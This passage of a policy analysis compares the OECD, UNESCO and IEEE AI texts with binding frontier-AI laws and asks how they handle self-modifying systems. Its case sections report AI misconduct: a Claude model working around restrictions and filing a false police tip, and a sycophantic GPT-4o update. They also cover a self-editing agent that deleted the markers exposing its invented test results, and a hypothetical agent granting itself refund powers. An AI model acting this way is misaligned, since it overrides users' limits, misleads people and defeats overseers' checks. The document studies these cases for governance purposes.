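5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide remedy, or help to provide it, where appropriate.

The guidance covers three groups of companies: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital; companies that design, build, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use them. A frontier developer is in the second group and may be in the others too. Its investors and cloud providers are in the first. The guidance covers a wider range of companies than most laws on frontier AI, so someone could file a complaint against an investor as well as the developer.

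A company's responsibility depends on whether it caused a harm, contributed to it or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that caused a harm should stop and help put it right, while one that is only linked to it should use its influence on whoever caused it. If a criminal attacked a hospital using the model from the earlier example, which writes malicious software in 4% of attempts, the developer would probably argue that it was only linked to the attack. The hospital could answer that the developer contributed to the attack by releasing a model with a known flaw. A contact point would have to choose between these positions, and its decision would set a useful precedent.

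The OECD intends the guidance to inform contact points' decisions about alleged violations. But it describes governments' recommendation to follow the guidelines as "distinct from matters of legal liability and enforcement", and it warns companies not to treat the guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law. The OECD chose not to specify which AI risks matter most, so that the guidance wouldn't become outdated. Each company identifies its own priorities.

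OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* calls this failure to identify the risks "a serious gap", but still recommends that campaigners cite the guidance in complaints. Both judgements seem right. A list of harms would have made it harder for a developer to overlook one, but a complainant can now cite a document about AI that governments have agreed on, and ask which of the six steps the developer skipped.

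### The IEEE and its certificates

The IEEE doesn't monitor who uses its standards or investigate complaints that a company has ignored one. Its certification programme, CertifAIEd, checks only products whose makers apply. A developer that fails an assessment, or never seeks one, can still sell its model.

Falsely claiming to meet a standard is riskier for a company than having no certificate. Many countries ban misleading advertising, so a company that wrongly told customers it met IEEE 7001 could face a lawsuit or action by a consumer protection authority. This gives cautious companies a reason not to claim compliance.

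### An outside index of countries

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy organisation, publishes an index that compares countries' AI policies. CAIDP asks the same questions about every country and gives points for the answers. Some questions ask whether a country has endorsed the OECD principles and UNESCO's Recommendation, and whether it is implementing them. Others cover topics such as public participation and independent oversight.

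The index is valuable because people outside government do the scoring. But countries earn endorsement points just for signing, and implementation is hard to judge from policy documents. CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* lists many countries' use of UNESCO's readiness method among the developments for 2024, describing it as "signaling progress" on the Recommendation. That is generous, since a government can complete a readiness assessment and change nothing. CAIDP also campaigns for particular AI policies, and it sent its own plan to the UN's advisory body on AI, so its choice of questions partly reflects what it wants governments to do. The index's main limitation is that it scores countries, so the United States gets one score, however differently OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI behave.

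### Where enforcement is missing

#### No duty on companies

No company has to accept the UNESCO or OECD text. A company that signs a pledge to follow one is bound only to the extent that the pledge's wording and local law provide.

#### No power to inspect

None of the three bodies can demand test results, internal messages or access to a model. A contact point works from what the two sides choose to send it. UNESCO recommends, in paragraph 51, that states set up "enforceable transparency protocols" that cover information of public interest held by private entities. A state that wrote this into law could require a developer to hand over safety tests that it could otherwise withhold.

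#### No sanction

None of the texts allows anyone to fine a company or halt a release. The strongest outcome is a public statement criticising the company by name, which could matter to a developer seeking investors or government customers. But a contact point has to accept the complaint first, and the Australian companies stayed anonymous because their contact point did not accept the complaint against them.

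#### No remedy for those harmed

UNESCO calls for an "effective remedy" against discrimination by algorithms (paragraph 29) and says people should be able to ask a named member of staff to review a decision that affects their rights (paragraph 38). The OECD says people harmed by an AI system's output should be able to challenge it. None of these clauses creates a fund, a tribunal or a right to compensation, so someone harmed by a model still has to rely on national law, mediation or the company's goodwill.

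#### Uneven membership

The table shows how the texts apply to the home states of the main frontier developers.

| Home state | Developers | UNESCO member? | Adheres to the OECD AI Principles? | Has an NCP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI | Not in November 2021; yes since 2023, until 31 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| China | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | Yes | No, only the G20 version | No |
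| France | Mistral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canada | Cohere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

From January 2027, neither UNESCO's text nor the OECD's will cover both leading AI powers, China and the United States. The OECD's already covers only the United States. UNESCO's will still cover China, but the United States is leaving the organization, which will also end American reporting duties under UNESCO's Constitution.

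The complaints system is slightly less uneven than the table suggests, because contact points also handle complaints about foreign companies operating in their countries. A German user could complain to Germany's contact point about DeepSeek, for example, though DeepSeek could decline to take part, as an American company could.

### What binding laws do differently

Three laws set duties specifically for developers of powerful models. The EU's and California's are in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

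| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model, have a copyright policy and summarise training data; for the most capable models, also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties: 2 August 2025. Fines: 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
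| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistle-blowers | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general; a new office in the financial regulator oversees developers | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

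For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would be about $1 million, or 26 minutes of turnover. The American penalties may still have some effect, because a lawsuit by a state's attorney general brings publicity and access to internal documents.

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can also demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, including through its source code, and ask a developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses, and no contact point has comparable powers.

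These laws do less for people who have been harmed. A person harmed by a frontier model can't sue for damages under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because only the state can bring a case. The AI Act's fines don't go to victims. Anyone who wants compensation still has to use ordinary liability law.

### A real case: the false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of these actions minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable",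 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

Several clauses fit these facts well.

| Clause | How it applies | Who could invoke it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO, paragraph 52: monitor all phases of the life cycle | Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip | Nobody; UNESCO takes no complaints | Nothing, unless a US authority chose to act |
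| UNESCO, paragraph 55: states investigate and redress harm | The tip went to a public service that investigates murders | US authorities, if they wished | An investigation under US law |
| OECD 1.3: make people aware that they are dealing with AI | A machine submitted a tip through a site meant for the public | The police or others with an interest, through the US contact point | An offer of mediation, then a public statement |
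| OECD 1.4: systems function appropriately, and people can override them | The model acted on a real website in a way nobody intended | The same | The same |
| OECD 1.5: keep records and manage risk in every phase | Records help to reconstruct what the model did; the delay suggests weak monitoring | The same | The same |
| IEEE 7009: fail-safe design | A fail-safe could have stopped the model at the restriction | A customer whose contract required the standard | A claim for breach of contract |

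UNESCO's clauses on AI in law enforcement are less relevant here than they sound, because paragraph 62 covers states that acquire AI systems for police work, and in this case the police were affected by someone else's system. The testing clause, paragraph 51, favours tests "in real-world conditions if needed" but contains no advice on protecting bystanders from them.

The OECD route is the only one open to an outsider, and a complaint would have had a reasonable start under the six criteria the Australian contact point applied. The police department has an interest in the matter. Anthropic's own disclosure substantiates the facts, the company operates internationally from a country with a contact point, and its model's actions are directly connected to the complaint. The fifth criterion concerns other legal proceedings, so it would depend on what the city or state did.

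The sixth, that the complaint contribute to the purposes of the guidelines, is harder to meet because Anthropic had already disclosed the incident and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A contact point might reasonably conclude that there was little left to achieve through mediation. The police could reply that the delay was the real problem and that they wanted a commitment to report such incidents faster. If they had filed on the day of the disclosure, they could have expected a decision in about January 2027 on whether the complaint would be accepted, and Anthropic could then have declined to mediate.

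Binding law would probably not have done much more. SB 53's reporting duty covers critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a tip that ended up as spam falls well short of that. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires grave harm, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force. Making a false report to the police is a crime in Pennsylvania only if done knowingly, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it.

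The consequences were that Anthropic restricted its own testing and the police complained in public. Both depended on Anthropic finding the tip in its records and deciding to report it. If it had found the tip and kept quiet, nobody could have used the UNESCO, OECD or IEEE texts to make it tell the police.

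## Do the texts cover AI systems that modify themselves or build their successors?

Neither the UNESCO text nor the OECD text mentions self-modification by name, and nor does the published scope of IEEE 7009, the standard on fail-safe design. A self-modifying system is an AI system that changes its own weights, code, instructions or memory, or does the research that produces its successor. The texts' general clauses still cover much of this, though they work best for changes to a released model and worst for the building of a successor. A self-modifying system is also harder to identify than the one that sent the false tip in the Philadelphia case, which Anthropic could name as a released model with a version number.

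### Three kinds of self-modification

The simplest kind of self-modifying system is a model whose weights keep changing after release. In September 2025, Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described how it updated its Tab model, which suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Cursor recorded which suggestions people accepted, trained the model on those records and released the new version, in a cycle that took up to two hours. A programmer could use four versions in a working day without noticing. Cursor's staff designed the cycle but didn't choose the individual changes to the model.

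Frontier developers also change models after release, though less often. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI, some testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and the company released the update.

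An agent can also rewrite its own code, instructions or memory while the model underneath stays the same. In 2025, researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, tries each edited version on programming tasks and keeps the promising ones for further editing. After 80 rounds, its success rate on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded the agent for no longer inventing results for tests it hadn't run. One version got a perfect score by deleting the markers the researchers used to detect invented results.

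A milder form of this is now common. Many agents save notes or instructions to a file and load them in the next session, so a mistake in the file affects everything the agent does afterwards.

The last kind is a model that does the research behind the next model. This was still modest in 2025, when Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had sped up part of Gemini's training software and cut training time by 1%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

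The end point would be what AI developers call recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says that "we are not there yet" and that it may never happen, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### How much of the work AI does now

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits in February 2025 (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did between 2021 and 2025.

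By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research teams were getting 3.1 workdays of work from coding agents for every human workday, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. A second post in the company's series, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026), described the agents' performance as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which is the running of a finished model. Top researchers spent as much as $23,000 a day on computing for their agents.

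Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because code and agent hours are only inputs. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It also reports that people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. For the UNESCO and OECD clauses, this division of labour matters more than the share of code AI writes, because both organisations are mostly concerned with who decides and who answers for the result.

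### How the clauses apply

The table shows whether each body's text covers each kind of self-modification. "In spirit" means that the clause's purpose fits the case but its wording doesn't clearly cover it.

| | OECD AI Principles | UNESCO Recommendation | IEEE 7009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights change after release | Applies: the definition includes adaptiveness after deployment, and 1.4b includes repair | Applies: monitoring (52). In spirit: testing before release (51) and re-certification (56) | In spirit: a fail-safe could restore the old version, but nothing has broken down |
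| Agent rewrites its own code, instructions or memory | Applies: override and repair (1.4b), record-keeping (1.5b) | Applies: monitoring (52). In spirit: ceding control (36) and re-certification (56) | Applies to the agent. Silent on an agent that alters its own fail-safe |
| Model does the research for its successor | Applies: risk management in every phase (1.5c). In spirit: override (1.4b) | Applies: monitoring (52). In spirit: ceding control (36). Silent before market release: testing (51) | Silent on the successor |

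#### Changing weights

The OECD has the best coverage of models that change after release, because its definition of an AI system now includes adaptiveness. This addition creates no duty, but it makes clear that the principles still apply to a system after it changes. The changed system should therefore stay safe throughout its lifecycle, and people should be able to repair it.

OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is a nearly perfect example of repair under clause 1.4b. OpenAI could withdraw the update because it still had the earlier version. A developer that overwrote its old weights every two hours would have no earlier version to restore, so for a model like Cursor's the clause implies keeping old versions, though the OECD doesn't say this explicitly.

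Under paragraph 51 of UNESCO's text, developers should test risky systems before releasing them on the market. It is unclear whether an update counts as a release. Neither reading is sensible for a model that changes every two hours, because developers would have to either test it broadly twelve times a day or rely on the first version's results for every later version.

UNESCO's paragraph 56 is more useful because it provides for "re-certification if necessary". It deals more directly than any other clause in the three texts with a system that changes beyond what was approved. But it has an effect only where a state has set up a certification scheme, and UNESCO doesn't specify what would make re-certification necessary.

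IEEE 7009 was originally meant for a different problem. Its project authorisation, which StandICT.eu reproduces, refers to systems that keep operating "after an intended or unintended malfunction" and can harm people. A chatbot that flatters its users has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it is doing what its training rewarded. An engineer could still apply the standard's approach by building an automatic return to the last good version.

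#### Agents that edit themselves

When the Darwin Gödel Machine deleted the markers that exposed its fabrications, it showed the kind of "undesired behaviour" that clause 1.4b covers. The researchers ran it in an isolated environment and could discard that version. The OECD's clause on traceability also fits, because a log of every edit lets someone trace when the behaviour started.

An agent that can edit its own program may also be able to edit its off switch. The OECD calls for override mechanisms to be "in place, as appropriate", but doesn't require developers to put them where the system can't alter them. A competent engineer would do so anyway, but someone in a hurry could build the switch into the agent's own code and still claim to have followed the clause.

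Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's text lets people cede control to AI systems "in limited contexts", as long as the decision to do so remains theirs. Suppose a shop manager lets an agent answer customers' emails, and the agent adds a line to its own instructions that allows it to issue refunds. The manager ceded control over emails but made no decision about refunds. The spirit of the paragraph implies that the manager should make that decision, but its wording doesn't require the agent to stop and ask, or the shop to check whether the agent's limits have changed.

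IEEE 7009 applies to an agent that modifies itself because the agent is an autonomous system. Its safe condition could be the last version that a person approved. But a system removing its own safeguards is a different kind of failure from those *Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* describes, such as worn components. The literature search for the standard included terms that would match "self-" and "learn", so the working group may well have found research on self-adapting systems, but this is weak evidence that the finished requirements cover them.

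#### Research on a successor

Building models is a phase of the OECD's lifecycle whether people or agents do the work, so a developer should manage the risks of that phase under clause 1.5c. The developer can't pass responsibility to the model that wrote the code, because the OECD defines AI actors as organisations and individuals. UNESCO likewise ties responsibility to people and existing legal entities.

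Clause 1.4b is less helpful here because it concerns stopping or repairing a system, while this risk can pass from one system to the next. If a model writes flawed training data for its successor, shutting down the first model does not repair the second. A developer would have to trace the flaw through everything the first model contributed, which at Anthropic could now include most of the code.

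Paragraph 36 of UNESCO's text is arguably the closest any of the texts comes to a limit. OpenAI describes its research today as work in which people have handed many tasks to AI but still make the decisions, which is compatible with the paragraph. Recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, where AI designs the next generation of AI without human involvement, would be incompatible, at least on a natural reading, because that is hardly a "limited context". A developer could reply that its board chose to cede control, so the decision remained human. UNESCO provides no way to settle the point.

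IEEE 7009, a standard for fail-safe design, doesn't address successors. A fail-safe can halt a research agent that starts deleting files, but an agent that is working as intended could build a worrying successor without triggering the fail-safe.

### Stable products, missing triggers

The strongest complaint about these texts is that they contain no trigger, meaning a rule set in advance about which changes require a fresh review. The trigger might be access to a new tool, a jump of ten points on a test, or any edit to the code that monitors the system. A model that changes every two hours goes through nearly 4,400 versions a year, too many to assess in full, so somebody has to decide which ones matter. The OECD's phrase is "on an ongoing basis" and UNESCO's is "if necessary", so a developer that reviews its model every January and one that reviews it after every jump in ability could both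 say that they comply.

Much of UNESCO's text also assumes a product that someone tests, releases and then monitors. Certification, including the IEEE's programme, makes the same assumption, since a certificate describes the system that the assessor examined. This criticism applies less to the OECD, which describes the lifecycle phases as iterative and "not necessarily sequential".

UNESCO also asks for testing only before market release, but self-improvement happens earlier, inside the company. Developers regard this period as risky. Anthropic has warned that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). In December 2025, OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

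Then there is the pace of revision.

| Date | Text or technology |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's large language models |
| 15 June 2017 | IEEE authorises the project that becomes IEEE 7009 |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | Ballot on IEEE 7009 |
| 3 May 2024 | OECD revises its principles |
| 5 July 2024 | IEEE publishes IEEE 7009 |
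| 12 November 2024 | IEEE authorises the standard's first extension, P7009.1 |
| February 2025 to May 2026 | Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rises from the low single digits to more than 80% |
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher |
| End of 2028 | P7009.1's authorisation runs out, if the usual four years apply |
| May 2029 | Deadline for the OECD's next report on its principles |

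IEEE SA took seven years and three weeks from authorisation to publication, nearly as long as large language models have existed. The extension, which IEEE lists as an active project, might not be finished before OpenAI's target date. The OECD's next report may come 14 months after that date, in 2029. The Recommendation allows up to ten years between later reports, so the following one may not appear until 2039.

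### Do general duties already cover change?

A defender of the texts can answer that general wording is meant to cover cases like this. UNESCO's life cycle starts with research and includes maintenance, and the OECD's duty to manage risk covers every phase. Neither depends on a particular technology, so both applied to self-modifying agents before anyone had built a good one. UNESCO also asks for governance measures that "take into account shifts in technologies" (paragraph 47) and for regular reviews of laws (paragraph 69). On this view, a clause about self-improvement written in 2019 would have reflected what people imagined then and might now be badly outdated.

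The duties apply in some form to all three kinds of self-modification, so self-improving AI is not free of legal or ethical constraints. For example, a company that lost track of what its agents had changed would already be violating the OECD's principles on records and risk management.

The complaint about pace is also weaker than the dates suggest. Principles about responsibility don't need revising for every new model, and the OECD can make changes before its five-year review is due. Its Council did so in 2023, when it changed its definition of an AI system. The OECD's digital policy committee also has a standing instruction to "develop and iterate further practical guidance", which it can do without reopening the Recommendation.

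But the reply doesn't address the missing triggers. General duties establish who is responsible and over what period, but not when a change is big enough that the developer should stop and reassess the system, which is most of the problem with self-modifying systems. The OECD could define that threshold in guidance, and IEEE working groups could define it in standards. Someone has to do so before the change happens, because a developer with a better model in hand and a competitor close behind has a strong incentive to decide that the change was too small to require reassessment.

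UNESCO chose to tie testing to market release. It could have kept the text technology-neutral and still required tests before a company gives a system broad access to the company's own research.

### What the IEEE proposed in 2016

One of the three bodies, IEEE, did publish a proposal for triggers, years before the UNESCO and OECD texts existed. It appeared in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), a draft that more than a hundred specialists wrote for public discussion. The fourth chapter dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly capable AI that works across many fields, and with superintelligence, which would exceed human ability.

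The chapter recommended that organisations set up review boards for projects "that aim to create very capable and autonomous AI systems". Each board would consist of impartial experts from different fields, who would work with the researchers from the start of the project. The board and the researchers would agree in advance which events trigger a special review. The draft gave three examples: the system dramatically outperforms expectations, performs "rapid self-improvement", or exhibits a "failure of corrigibility". A corrigible system lets its operators shut it down or modify it, or at least doesn't resist.

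This would have suited the Darwin Gödel Machine. Before the experiment, a board could have written down that a gain of more than ten percentage points, or any edit to the monitoring code, would stop the run until its members had reviewed it. Both then happened during the experiment. The draft gave no figure for "rapid", so each board would have had to choose one. A badly chosen figure would have made the trigger useless, but a colleague or an auditor could still have pointed to it.

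Other parts of the chapter also remain relevant. It recommended that systems fail gracefully in the event of an "unexpected rapid capability gain", and that developers make systems safe by design and treat isolation, tripwires and limits on action as a second line of defence. It used the programming language C as an example of why safety has to come early. C's designers chose a compact way to store text that made programs vulnerable to a common type of attack, which still affects software decades later.

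The proposal had weaknesses. It was a "candidate recommendation" in a discussion draft, so it had less standing than even a voluntary standard. The boards were to "support and oversee" researchers, but the draft did not say they could stop a project. The organisation under review would appoint its own reviewers, and the draft cited Google DeepMind's existing board as a model.

The IEEE then left the chapter on AGI and superintelligence out of the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019. According to the acknowledgements, three committees' chapters were omitted "for timing reasons". The other two were on autonomous weapons and extended reality, which includes virtual reality. The IEEE could add the chapters to the book or publish them elsewhere once they had passed review.

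The IEEE gave the same explanation, "timing", for the delay of all three chapters, including the one on extended reality, which is hardly a taboo subject. The editors also thanked the AGI committee's leaders, Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah, by name. The evidence therefore doesn't support the suspicion that the IEEE found AGI too speculative or too awkward. Still, a full draft of the AGI chapter had been public for more than two years, so "timing" doesn't explain the delay.

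The edition that people now cite has no preset triggers for self-improvement. The closest passage is a recommendation, in the summary of its legal chapter, that governments and industry identify decisions they should "never" delegate to autonomous systems. Those could include the decision to train a successor, but the summary doesn't suggest this. The IEEE has taken up rogue AI again in P3395, its unfinished standard on safeguards for AI models.

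### Texts that name the risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) shows that officials and outside experts can write such triggers. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, and Meta declined to sign it. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones.

The chapter's appendices, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, name all three kinds of self-modification fairly closely. They list capabilities that may be a source of risk, including the ability to "adaptively learn new tasks", to "self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment", and to "automate AI research and development". Every signatory must assess four risks, one of which is loss of control, described as including the risk of a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or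 AI systems".

Signatories also promise to act at particular moments:

- They run lighter tests throughout development, at trigger points that they define in advance. These can depend on elapsed time, computing power, the stage of development or a model's access to tools.
- They update their risk report if a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools. If they put a deliberate change of this kind on the market, they finish the new assessment first.
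- They update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.
- They reassess their whole safety framework if the way they develop models is about to change so much that the risks could become unacceptable.

The last of these could apply when a company hands its research to agents, even if no individual model looks dangerous. The condition about material change also suits a model that changes every two hours, because it would require a new report for a version that gained a significant new ability but not for most of the 4,400 versions.

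The Code partly shares UNESCO's weakness about market release, because it covers a model's internal use less thoroughly than its launch. A full assessment is due "at least before placing the model on the market". A model that stays inside the company gets the lighter tests, at points the company chose. Bad results can lead to a full assessment before release, and signatories' frameworks have to take account of models they are developing or using as well as those they sell.

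The experts who chaired the drafting expected the text to become outdated. They recommended regular reviews, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also wanted the EU's AI Office to have a foresight unit, because following frontier AI developments was "nobody's job" there at the time.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter could be that specific partly because the chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations, whereas UNESCO and the OECD had a far wider audience.

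#### Developers' own thresholds

Some developers had already written thresholds of this kind into their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared the versions current in November 2025 and found that three contained thresholds for automated AI research.

| Developer and version | One threshold | Another threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | The model helps as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
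| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | The model fully automates the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | The model speeds up AI progress dramatically, to roughly two years' worth in one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at a similar cost |

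These thresholds fill the gap in the international texts more directly than anything UNESCO, the OECD or IEEE has published. They don't depend on a sale, so they can apply to a model that only employees use. They are also tied to specific actions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the company should strengthen security at the lower threshold and halt further development at the higher one until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

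Not every company's framework has a threshold for AI research. Meta's framework of July 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A company can also rewrite its own thresholds, or what it promises to do on reaching them, and the four largest American developers have since loosened their pledges to pause. An OECD principle is vague, but OpenAI can't amend it on its own.

Measurement is also difficult. Claude's 80% share of Anthropic's code doesn't show that it can do everything an entry-level researcher does, because researchers at that level also choose experiments, notice odd results and ask for help. The causes of faster progress are even harder to identify. If models improve twice as fast in a year when a company also doubles its computing power, its staff will disagree about how much of the speedup came from AI.

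The 2016 draft would have given such arguments to a board of impartial experts, while the frameworks let the company decide. OpenAI's "research intern" sounds close to the first threshold in OpenAI's row of the table, but OpenAI decides whether that threshold has been crossed.

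## Should frontier AI rest on non-binding texts, and what could strengthen them?

Legal scholars disagree about whether voluntary texts are a sensible response to fast-moving technology or a way to put off binding rules. Enough has happened since 2019 to check many of their claims.

### The case for soft law

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued for soft law in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). The "pacing problem" is that technology changes faster than legislators can protect people from it. His example is nanotechnology. In about 2006 some experts insisted that only binding law could govern it, and 15 years later the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law can start sooner and apply across borders, and its drafters can drop the parts that fail.

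Marchant concludes that soft law works better when it has indirect enforcement and when people see it as legitimate. For example, the top journals expect stem cell researchers to show that they followed agreed standards, so a scientist who ignores the standards can't publish there. Most AI soft law lacks such enforcement. Marchant and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, compiled a database of 634 AI soft law programmes, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised.

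In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2025) defend private technical standards as a "second-best" option. An ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but these aims conflict because democratic procedures take time. Mueller and Yoo therefore want to compare standards with regulation as it works in practice, and they argue that standards draw on more expertise and adapt faster. This comparison is fair if it also judges standards bodies on their actual record. However, the argument gives little support to the UNESCO and OECD principles, because Mueller and Yoo think abstract principles alone give developers little guidance.

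### The case against

The AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020). Hagendorff's main objection was that breaking them has no consequences. Companies can use the guidelines as marketing and suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough.

Marchant concedes in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the "good guys" comply while the "bad guys" do not, and that soft law sometimes amounts to "whitewashing". The Hiroshima reports partly fit this pattern of uneven compliance, since Meta and xAI have stayed out, though this doesn't prove that they behave worse than the companies that report. UNESCO's text has had limited use as publicity, because very few large companies cite it.

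Capture by industry is the other main charge. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that relying too much on industry for technical standards creates a "democratic deficit", because private actors end up making choices about values that belong to the public. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the criticism comes from inside the industry. Governments also weaken texts, as they have their own reasons to prefer vague commitments. UNESCO's draft lost several of its stronger phrases after it went to them.

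### Is soft law really quicker?

The table compares how long some voluntary texts and laws took, from the formal start of work to adoption.

| Text | Kind | Start | Adoption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary code | May 2023 | October 2023 | 5 months |
| OECD AI Principles | Recommendation | September 2018 | May 2019 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Law | January 2025 | September 2025 | 9 months |
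| UNESCO Recommendation | Recommendation | November 2019 | November 2021 | 2 years |
| EU AI Act | Law | April 2021 | June 2024 | 3 years 2 months |
| IEEE 2863 | Recommended practice | February 2020 | June 2026 | 6 years 4 months |

The OECD and the G7 were clearly faster than the EU. But the IEEE took about twice as long to produce a recommended practice as the EU took to pass a long and contentious law. California was nearly as quick as the OECD if SB 53 is counted alone, but SB 53 followed an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Counting from that earlier bill, California took about 20 months, which is still less than UNESCO took.

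So speed is an advantage of short, general texts more than of soft law as such. According to Tech Monitor, about 90% of the 634 programmes in the Arizona database, or some 570, date from 2017 to 2019. Some of that speed probably came from leaving out the hardest part, since most programmes had no public way to ensure delivery.

### Does it lead to law or delay it?

Marchant argues that soft law often becomes binding later. Liu's *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) examines one American case where this happened and one where it didn't.

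One voluntary text that succeeded was the cybersecurity framework that NIST, the US standards agency, published in 2014. In 2016 officials reorganised the annual security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. A 2017 executive order then gave agencies 90 days to report how they were applying it, and agencies that did badly risked cuts to their IT budgets. Government contractors had to follow. Ohio, Utah and other states later gave companies a defence against data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes matched recognised standards such as this one. Private companies that run critical infrastructure can still ignore the framework.

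The Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in 2012 and promised to work with Congress to make it law, but the effort failed. Companies attacked the 2015 draft bill as a threat to innovation, campaigners objected to its loopholes, and nobody in Congress sponsored it.

Liu's explanation is that the government controlled its agencies' budgets and its suppliers' contracts but had no similar control over how Facebook treated its users. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the explanation is plausible. It implies that voluntary AI rules will become binding first for models that governments buy.

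The latest American text, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, is also voluntary. It calls for developers to submit unreleased frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before trusted partners get them, which is earlier than the testing UNESCO recommends. But the order explicitly forbids mandatory licensing, which could have been one way to make it binding.

Britain is a current test of the claim that soft law causes delay. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but the government wants international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks last for most of 2027, Britain will go at least another year without a dedicated AI law. The government could reply that common rules would achieve more than a law in one country.

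Governments can endorse voluntary principles and still pass binding laws. Most EU countries signed up to the OECD principles in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act two years later. Voluntary texts probably delay laws mainly where a government was already reluctant to legislate.

### Technical standards as a middle path

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) argued that technical standards could achieve some things national laws can't, because they reach many countries and are written by experts. Although standards are nominally voluntary, other institutions can enforce them. World Trade Organization rules, for example, require member states to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

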